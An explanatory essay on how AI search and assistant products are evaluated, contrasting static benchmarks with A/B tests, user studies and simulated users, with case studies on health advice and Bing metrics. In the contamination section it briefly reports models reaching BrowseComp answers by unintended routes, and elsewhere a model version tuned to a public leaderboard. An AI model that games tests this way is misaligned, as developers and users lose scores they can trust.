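# Live user tests versus benchmark scores for AI search and assistant products

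## What benchmarks and live tests measure, and the case for live tests

An AI search engine takes a question, retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with links to the pages. AI assistants such as ChatGPT do this too, alongside drafting, coding and conversation. The companies behind these products keep changing the models inside them, and before each change they have to decide whether the new version is better. A company can score the new version on a set of test questions, or give it to real users and measure how they respond. Some researchers and executives now argue that real users' responses should count for more.

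In an invented example of such a decision, a company is considering a new model for its search engine. On a static benchmark of 1,000 factual questions, the new model gets 78% right and the old one 70%. Paid raters who see both models' answers to the same query side by side pick the new model's answer 55% of the time. In a two-week A/B test, people who got the new model come back slightly less often than those who kept the old one, possibly because its answers take three seconds longer to appear. The company releases the new model anyway, and in the next month's usage log, more people rephrase their questions than before. An election fell in that month, so nobody can tell whether the model or the news caused the change. These results are compatible because each method measures something different.

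A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and a company runs it without any users. It is quick to repeat, and anyone with the questions and access to the model can check the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, lists speed and exact repeatability among the strengths of automated tests. It also warns that these tests can create false confidence if they do not match real usage.

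In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. When the company pays that person and supplies the prompt, the comparison is a form of offline evaluation, which is any test run before users see the system. Static benchmarks and tests graded by a second language model are also offline evaluations. Some of these grading models are reward models, which developers train to predict human judgments. Paid raters can handle subjective questions that a scoring rule can't, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and they judge answers to questions they didn't ask.

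A live test is any measurement a company makes while people use the system for their own purposes. The strictest kind is the A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups' outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. Usage logs record what people do with whatever version they have. They can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but without random assignment, a shift in the log could have many causes.

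Both kinds of live test need a sign of whether the user was satisfied. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a vote or a thumbs-down. An implicit signal is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgment, such as a click, the time spent reading or a rephrased query. It is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for something the company wants to know but cannot measure directly. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a large Chinese AI assistant. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, a rate of 0.16%. They repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, and in 756 cases they sent the next message too soon to have read the answer properly. A company that counted only dislikes would miss almost all of these signs, but the more frequent behaviours are less certain signs of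 dissatisfaction. Someone who repeats a request may be annoyed or may want a second version of a poem, and Hong and colleagues point out that a user who shares an answer may be praising it or complaining about it.

### SimpleQA and BrowseComp

Two OpenAI benchmarks show what a static score measures. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong and a second person independently reached the same reference answer. After a third person checked 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions in the set were faulty.

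A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline figure is the F-score, 2ab/(a + b), which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model got right (a) and the percentage it got right among those it attempted (b). In the original results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 35%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. Wei and colleagues also describe a rule that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus p for an error. With p set at 1, the order reverses, with GPT-4o scoring −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2. A search company that considers wrong answers worse than missing ones would therefore choose a different model from one that relies on the F-score.

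Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, also found that the original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, some wrong reference answers, and too many questions about science and technology. They cut it to 1,000 questions and intended developers to run it without a search tool, to test what a model remembers. On that version, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is real progress in recall, but the test doesn't measure how well a search product looks things up. Models with a browsing tool already had little room left to improve on the original SimpleQA by the spring of 2025, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025).

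OpenAI built BrowseComp to address that problem. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and a system may have to search tens or hundreds of websites to answer one. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve them. The score is the percentage of final answers that are correct. Scores have risen quickly, and Steel.dev, which keeps a public list of results, gives 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026.

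### The argument for live tests

The argument has four premises, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

Real prompts differ from test prompts. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that success on difficult edge cases may be a poor guide to how people experience an assistant in everyday use. King, Miroyan and Wu report that only about one in five queries on Search Arena, a public site where visitors vote on AI search answers, was a simple factual question. Hong and colleagues took 4,900 conversations in which a user had disliked the assistant's answer, had 26 models write new replies, and scored the replies with a reward model they had trained on real likes and dislikes. Newer models tended to score higher, but the link was moderate, with a rank correlation between release date and score of 0.52 across 16 models (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85). The reward model rated 44.5% of replies from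 Claude Opus 4.7, a very strong coding model, as satisfactory, compared with 49.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results are suggestive at best, because no user saw the new replies and the reward model agreed with real feedback only 77% of the time in a separate test.

Users also experience the whole product, including its speed, layout and retrieval, while a benchmark often isolates the model. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, ran BrowseComp in August 2026 with four models and four search providers, and the score depended on the search setup even when the model stayed the same. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 search turns, scored 89.0%. A company that assumes this score comes from the model alone, and then uses the model with its own cheaper search, may get a different result.

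The user also affects how well a system performs. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, to two models of that time, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They also recruited 650 paid participants to answer the same questions by chatting with one of the models. On their own, the models differed by 25 percentage points on average. When people used them, the gap was 9 points for participants who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves. Participants left out details that the benchmark prompt always includes, which hurt the stronger model, and they sometimes caught mistakes, which the weaker model made more often. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between them, and the size of that difference matters if the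 stronger model costs several times as much to run. Because participants answered assigned questions for a small bonus, this was a controlled experiment and not a live test, but it isolates the effect of the user better than a live test could.

The third premise is that fixed tests leak and become targets. Once a question and its answer are on the web, later models may learn them in training, and a search system can find them during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced what such systems read while answering medical exam questions. Nearly a quarter of the answers to one older benchmark could be found on the web, and a system that found one was right over 95% of the time. This inflated the overall score by at most 4% in the sets they examined. Anthropic found the same problem in BrowseComp. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score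 from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detection method found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Leaks of this size cannot explain a twenty-point lead, but they could easily change the ranking of systems with close scores.

A larger distortion comes from what models already know. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all search tools and gave each model four attempts at every BrowseComp question; the best model answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once. On 335 new questions about obscure events of the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, and their BrowseComp rankings did not predict their new rankings, even though human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. The researchers do not attribute this to leaked answers alone, since a model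 with broad knowledge can guess an answer and then use the web to confirm it. Their remedy was a fresher benchmark. Live use also provides new questions, which nobody has to write, but they come without correct answers to grade against.

Finally, many requests have no single right answer. King and colleagues mention product comparisons, personal recommendations and explanations of unfamiliar ideas. SimpleQA excludes such requests by design. Even a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to specify "which city", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would otherwise be correct. A person using a search engine asks the loose question and expects the system to work out what they mean, and two people may be happy with different replies. This premise is hard to dispute, but it supports human judgment in general, which paid raters could supply before release. The case for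 live tests also depends on the claim that only the person who asked knows what they wanted.

The best-known advocate of this position is probably Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), he said that public benchmarks are often skewed towards things no normal person does in Meta's product, and that many are "quite easily gameable." Meta therefore tried to guide its work by the value people reported, what they said they wanted, and their "revealed preferences", meaning what their behaviour shows they want. Zuckerberg had a stake in this criticism. The example in the interview was Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which the released version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked well below a version Meta had tuned for the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is also not a static benchmark, since it ranks models by the votes of visitors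 who type their own prompts. The complaint about gaming therefore applies to any score a company can optimise for, including its own A/B metrics.

### The argument against relying on them

Users often cannot check an answer because they do not already know it, and a fluent false reply looks much like a true one. King and colleagues found that answers with more citations win more votes, and suggest that the links make a response feel grounded even if nobody clicks on them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had liked in testing. Live feedback can include only the errors that users notice, a limit that benchmarks with answer keys do not have.

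Live tests also find faults only after people have used the faulty version. An A/B test on 1% of ten million users exposes 100,000 of them, and it doesn't measure versions the company never deployed. Anthropic says an A/B test usually takes days or weeks to reach a significant result, given enough traffic, whereas developers can run automated tests on every change to the code. It recommends automated tests as the first line of defence, and A/B tests for significant changes once there are enough users.

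Outsiders usually cannot check the results of live tests. Usage logs contain private conversations, and a company that announces a successful A/B test normally publishes a summary of its own choosing. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test, and even the company cannot repeat it exactly, because the users and the news have changed. Outside researchers can, however, inspect a static benchmark and correct its errors. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher at Anthropic then read the tasks and found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. The errors reflect badly on the benchmark, but the researcher could find them because the test was open to inspection. Search benchmarks have less of this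 advantage than others. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) objects that systems tested on the live web depend on search services that change without notice, and replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents so that others can repeat the results.

Rare, serious errors are the hardest for live tests to detect because they barely affect averages. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous answer once in 20,000 queries and the new one once in 10,000. On a service with ten million queries a day, that is 500 more dangerous answers daily, but average satisfaction would not visibly change. An A/B test could count the dangerous answers directly. At the usual statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group needs roughly 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Here that is about 470,000 per group, and somebody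 would have to identify the dangerous ones. A static benchmark of a few hundred risky questions could show the same difference in an afternoon, provided its writers had thought of the right questions.

### Preference, continued use and benefit

A survey is a simpler way to learn what users think. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey about seven assistants, advertised mainly on Reddit and in professional networks. It drew 388 responses, though the comparisons between products use a second wave of 237. Respondents rated their satisfaction with each assistant they used from 1 to 5, and said why they started using it and what frustrated them. The top three scored almost the same, with Claude at 3.80 and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both at 3.78. Invented facts were the most common complaint, in 38 of 170 comments, followed by refusals and content filters in 26.

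The data are too weak to support Awan and colleagues' interpretation of the near-tie, which is that above some threshold of capability, things like interface and price matter more to users than further benchmark gains. Only 45 people rated Claude, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. Most answers on a five-point scale also fall within the same narrow range, and the survey did not compare its ratings with any benchmark scores. Most respondents were daily users who had chosen their own tools.

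Other figures in the survey are more useful because they show that usage doesn't always match satisfaction. ChatGPT and DeepSeek had the same average rating, but 67% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 24% had used DeepSeek. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while people who came to it from another product rated it 2.82. Habit may explain part of that gap, and some early users who disliked ChatGPT may have stopped using it. Either way, a company that looked only at usage could mistake the advantage of an early start for a better product.

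Preference is what people say or choose when asked to judge: a vote between two answers, a thumbs-up, a survey rating. Continued use is whether they come back, and engagement is a broader term for how often and how much they use a product. A search engine that settles a question in one visit may look worse on engagement than one that needs three. Benefit is whether the person ends up better off, for example with a correct fact, a good purchase or the right decision about seeing a doctor. A company can collect votes and return visits automatically, but to measure benefit it needs to find out how things turned out or set a task where the right outcome is known in advance. Chang and colleagues could measure benefit because their questions had answer keys. In mathematics, people working with GPT-4o scored higher than people working alone but lower than GPT-4o alone.

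## Health advice: benchmark scores against tests with real users

Researchers can also measure the benefit of health advice, because doctors can agree in advance on what a person with certain symptoms should do. Language models do very well on medical questions when tested without users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the public could use that knowledge. People who asked a chatbot about a described illness were no better at deciding where to seek care than people who looked it up in their usual way, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

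Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through a website for paid research participants, and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. Each person received up to two of ten scenarios, which described symptoms and included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

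The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An action counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice, while a list of conditions needed at least one that was on the doctors' list. Each group supplied 600 responses. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models.

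| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | at most about 48% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The 48% is an upper limit calculated from the odds. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Across all four groups, 43.0% of the chosen actions were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate the problem's urgency.

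The drop in naming conditions is large, but the choice of action matters more to a patient, and the models could have helped less with it. If participants had copied the models' choices, their share of correct actions would have risen from about 43% to 56%. This is consistent with earlier research. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care and found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people.

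On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment." Their data support the claim about online searches for naming a condition, but not for choosing an action. They did not test unaided judgment separately.

### Where the right answers were lost

Correct information was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time on average in conversations with participants (65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+). The drop of about 26 percentage points occurred because the model either never received the necessary details or misread them. At least another 34 points were lost because participants left the relevant condition out of their final answers even though the model had mentioned it.

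Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what users left out. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who asked about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The model suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed the model to gallstones.

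The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts they began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others they focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the most serious example, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room, and neither could have known from the reply alone whether the advice was right.

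Even when the right condition came up, participants had trouble picking it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a longer list has more chances of containing a correct condition. But patients have to act on something, and if a chatbot lists three possibilities without making clear which one matters, they have to make that difficult judgment themselves, though they are poorly equipped to do so.

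### Medical exam questions and ChatBench

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with the participants' results in each scenario. The models usually scored at least 60%, the passing mark. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In 26 of them, it was also higher than the share who chose the right action. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. Exam scores on a condition were also a poor predictor of how well participants did in the scenario about it.

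The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Only six of the MedQA questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, so the scores for individual scenarios are rough. A company also usually wants to know which of two models will serve its users better, and three models with similar results with users provide little evidence about whether MedQA would pick the right one.

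ChatBench, in which Chang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into conversations, is more useful for that purpose because its two models differed greatly in ability. The benchmark ranked them correctly but exaggerated the difference, as described in the previous section. Each participant received twelve questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, answered three alone and discussed nine with a chatbot. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type each question themselves, as they would with one of their own.

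The gap between the model's score alone and its users' scores varied by subject and model. In high school mathematics, GPT-4o alone got 85% right, people who went straight to GPT-4o got 70%, and people without a chatbot got 41%. In physics the figures were 97%, 84% and 55%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the high school mathematics score barely dropped, from 64% for the model alone to 62% for its users. In moral reasoning, people using Llama got 72% and the model alone got 49%, although people without a chatbot got 79%. A company therefore can't subtract a predictable amount from its benchmark result to estimate how well people will do with its model.

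Some of the gap also depends on how researchers run the benchmark. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the scores differed from the users' results by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models write a normal answer, which a company could do without recruiting anybody, cut the average difference to 10 points.

In ChatBench, most of the loss with GPT-4o happened before the model gave an answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but that the participant got wrong. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%, often because the participant had asked a different or incomplete question. In the health study, the larger loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition.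 This is probably because ChatBench participants only had to match the reply to one of four options, whereas the health participants had to choose among several plausible illnesses with no options to check them against.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether chatbots help. GPT-4o users in ChatBench easily beat people working alone in mathematics and physics, while chatbot users in the health study did not beat the control group. The comparison groups explain at least some of this difference. People working alone in ChatBench were not supposed to look anything up, but Bean and colleagues' control group could use the whole web. Most research compares people with an AI system to people without one, and usually finds that the AI helps. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than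 people alone in 85% of studies, though on average they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Ordinary search is harder to beat, but it is the relevant comparison for a search company because its users would otherwise use it.

### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some developers have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human results. They also behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

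The simulated results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A slope of 1 on the line relating simulated to real results would mean that differences between scenarios carried over fully to real patients. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, depending on the model, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. A company that relied on these simulations would have overestimated how well its product worked and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

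Chang and colleagues had more success after training GPT-4o to play the user, using real conversations about 237 of their questions. They tested it on the other 159. Training raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy on individual questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. Before training, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make, so its results greatly overestimated how well people would do.

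The improvement looks less impressive when compared with using no simulated user at all. The models' free-text scores alone had correlations of 0.49 and 0.61 with the human results, so the untrained simulator was worse than no simulator, and for Llama the trained one was only slightly better. Chang and colleagues also tested the trained simulator on the same two models that appeared in its training conversations. We therefore don't know whether it would predict how people do with a new model, which is what a company would want it for. It might still be useful for checking many small changes between human studies, as long as somebody keeps collecting human data to check it against.

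### What the health study supports

Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release in healthcare, and their results justify that. The results give much less support to companies judging their products by votes, return visits or other signs of satisfaction, because the researchers graded answers against doctors' choices, regardless of whether participants liked them. Their test used an answer key, as a static benchmark does, but included real users.

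An ordinary A/B test has no such key, because a search company doesn't know which of its users has a haemorrhage. The person who was told to lie down in a dark room might have found that advice clear and reassuring. Citations can also make an answer more attractive to lay users, whether or not the cited sources support it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated answers to patient-style questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the lay people to understand. With Gemini, lay people tended to place more trust in the more accurate answers. The groups are too small to settle much, but the ChatGPT result points to a real risk that a company rewarding easy reading would favour less complete medical advice.

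The health study was not a live test either. Its participants were well enough to do a short paid task, and they described someone else's symptoms from a written scenario. People with real symptoms can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, but they may also be frightened or too ill to read a long reply. These differences could make the gap in real use smaller or larger than the one the study found. Participants also used a plain chat window, so the results do not cover the follow-up questions, warnings and page design that a company might build into a finished health product.

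### Whether the gap has narrowed

All three models in the study date from 2024, and current models are far stronger. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a score of 97.4% for Gemini on US licensing exam questions. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of Bean's co-authors, a family doctor, responds that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. That warning is reasonable, but exam scores and other tests of models alone can neither confirm nor refute it, because the original finding was about what happens when people use the models.

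Tests without real users do show that some of the models' own weaknesses lasted beyond 2024. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered each case several times without changing it, GPT-5's advice about seeking care was sometimes right and sometimes wrong in 42% of cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies in that study, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

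In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran their own experiment on the information that users leave out. They gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four scripted conversations that began with vague or misleading complaints. One patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which together could mean a life-threatening complication. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This happened in none of the 12 when the models were also instructed to ask the most important questions first. Even with this instruction, only one of the three first replies in the vomiting case included a question about chronic illness or medication, compared with none without it.

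A much larger study with real symptoms suggests that asking questions does help. Between June 2025 and April 2026, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians compared the chatbot's suggestions with the diagnoses that 517 of these users said they had received from a healthcare provider. Measured by whether the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions, the four versions that asked for more were on average about 28% more accurate in these cases than the one that let users lead.

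This was close to an A/B test with known correct answers, and a company could run something similar in other areas where it can later learn the right answer. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, and did not measure whether users understood it or made better decisions because of it. They attribute the gap in the earlier health study largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. Yet in that study, more correct answers were lost after the chatbot had mentioned them than before, and a better interview would not necessarily prevent that.

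Users with medical training seem to have less trouble. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details to provide and which suggestions to take seriously, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a Google chatbot also took histories from real patients while physicians watched, but that study had no comparison group.

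None of these studies repeats the original comparison with current models, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed for ordinary users. The closest match is a completed Chinese trial with 6,360 lay participants. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives no results. Participants gave a diagnosis and chose a level of care, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answered again. Comparing each person's two answers should show how much each tool helped. However, the exclusion rules could favour DeepSeek. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search users only if they finished in under three. If hasty users also make more mistakes, this difference could remove more of the poor answers from the DeepSeek group.

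## Bing: telling success from failure when nobody clicks

A search company has no answer key like the one doctors supplied for the health study, so it has to infer from people's behaviour whether they found what they wanted. For years search companies relied mainly on clicks, treating a user who opened a result as probably satisfied and one who opened nothing as probably not. AI answers make that rule less reliable, because someone can read the answer on the results page and leave satisfied without clicking. Microsoft, which owns Bing, has published a good deal about this problem. Its researchers described in 2012 how a fault that made Bing worse also made it appear to improve, and in 2026 they published a new way to measure searches that end without a click.

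### How an A/B test works in a search engine

In a search engine's A/B test, each user stays in the same randomly assigned group on every visit. The company calculates a metric for each user, such as the number of visits, and compares the two groups' averages.

Even if the two versions were identical, the averages would differ slightly because the groups contain different people. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For two groups of n users each, it is σ√(2/n), where σ, the metric's standard deviation, measures how much the metric varies from user to user. Companies usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When a change has no effect, that happens in about 5% of tests.

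Before the test starts, the company has to decide how many users it needs. That depends on d, the smallest difference it wants to detect, and on the power of the test, which is the chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For the conventional power of 80%, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 because the measured difference will often fall somewhat below the true one. Setting d = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.68σ²/d². Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, round this up to 16σ²/d², which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) call a widely adopted rule of thumb. If the outcome is a simple yes or no, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of users with a yes. The number of users needed in each group is then:

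n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Suppose 85% of users succeed in their search, so that p(1 − p) is 0.1275. To detect a change of one percentage point, the company needs 16 × 0.1275/0.01² = 20,400 users in each group. To detect a tenth of a point it needs about 2 million, because a difference ten times smaller requires a group a hundred times larger. On a service with ten million searches a day, a tenth of a point is 10,000 searches, so a large company may well care about a change that a small one has too few users to detect. The formula also assumes one independent outcome per user. Searches by the same person are not independent, so a company that counts each one separately will think its results are more precise than they are.

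A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change had no effect. The chance that a particular win is real also depends on how often the company's ideas work, so a significant result doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the improvement is real. Kohavi and colleagues put the success rate at Bing at about 15%. At that rate, 150 of 1,000 ideas would be real improvements, and tests with 80% power would detect 120 of them. About 21 of the other 850 would look like improvements by chance, so 21 of the 141 apparent wins, or 15%, would be false. If the tests had only 20% power, the false share would be 41.5%.

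Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, since only results inflated by chance can reach significance. Kohavi and colleagues criticize a published test of a web page that was reported to have increased conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted) by 337%. In that test, 3 of 82 visitors converted in one group and 12 of 75 in the other. By the formula above, the site would have needed 41,642 visitors per group to detect a 10% relative increase.

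### The fault that raised queries and revenue

A large, well-run test can still lead to the wrong decision if the company chooses the wrong metric. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again when the first results failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Bing's executives judged its progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so the bug looked like a great success by those measures. Kohavi and colleagues point out that judging experiments this way would lead Bing to make its results worse on purpose.

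To find a better metric, they broke the number of queries down into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret, since it may rise because people are struggling and fall because they found the answer quickly or gave up. The remaining measure was sessions per user, chosen on the theory that satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

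There is some evidence that people react to quality for a long time. In another Bing experiment, a bug gave users what Kohavi and colleagues call a really bad experience, and three months later those users' behaviour had not fully returned to its earlier level. Live testing can therefore do less obvious harm, both to users and to later experiments. Bing used to assign the same groups of users to one experiment after another, so the effects of a bad version could distort the next test. To address this, the researchers randomised users again for each experiment.

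Revenue can also rise without search getting worse. Kohavi's later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares its title with the 2012 paper, describes a new layout for Bing's ad titles that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. The increase was large enough to trigger an automatic alert for suspected bugs, but it held up when Bing repeated the experiment several times. A company looking only at revenue could not have told this change from the bug.

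*Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) names two qualities that a live metric needs. The first is directionality, which means the metric goes up when users' experience improves and down when it gets worse. The second is sensitivity, the ability to produce a significant result when there is a real effect. Queries per user lacked directionality. Sessions per user is better on directionality but has poor sensitivity, because few changes a search company makes lead people to search noticeably more often. In his slides *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi models the effects of Bing's experiments on sessions per user as centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A reported gain of 2% would be so far outside that range that the sensible response is to look for a bug. If the standard deviation of sessions per user were equal to its average,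 a test would need about 2.6 million users per group to detect a change of 0.25%.

Running the test for longer doesn't solve this problem. A longer test makes most metrics more precise because it brings in more users. With sessions per user, however, the gap between heavy and light users widens faster than the average grows, which cancels out the benefit of the extra users. Over 31 days of Bing data, precision hardly changed. The company has to put more users into the test each day instead. People also need time to notice that a search engine has improved before they start using it more, as *Using the Delay in a Treatment Effect to Improve Sensitivity* (2017) points out, and this delay makes the effect even harder to detect in a short test.

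### Novelty effects

Users' first reactions can also mislead a company. In a novelty effect, people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest. In the opposite case, which Kohavi and colleagues call a primacy effect, regular users are slower with an unfamiliar layout until they get used to it. When Microsoft's MSN home page began to open its Hotmail link in a separate tab, people clicked the link repeatedly, probably because the new tab surprised them. The effect later shrank but remained positive, and Microsoft kept the change. To check for novelty, a company can plot the difference between the groups day by day, leave out the first week, or count only new users, who have no old habits.

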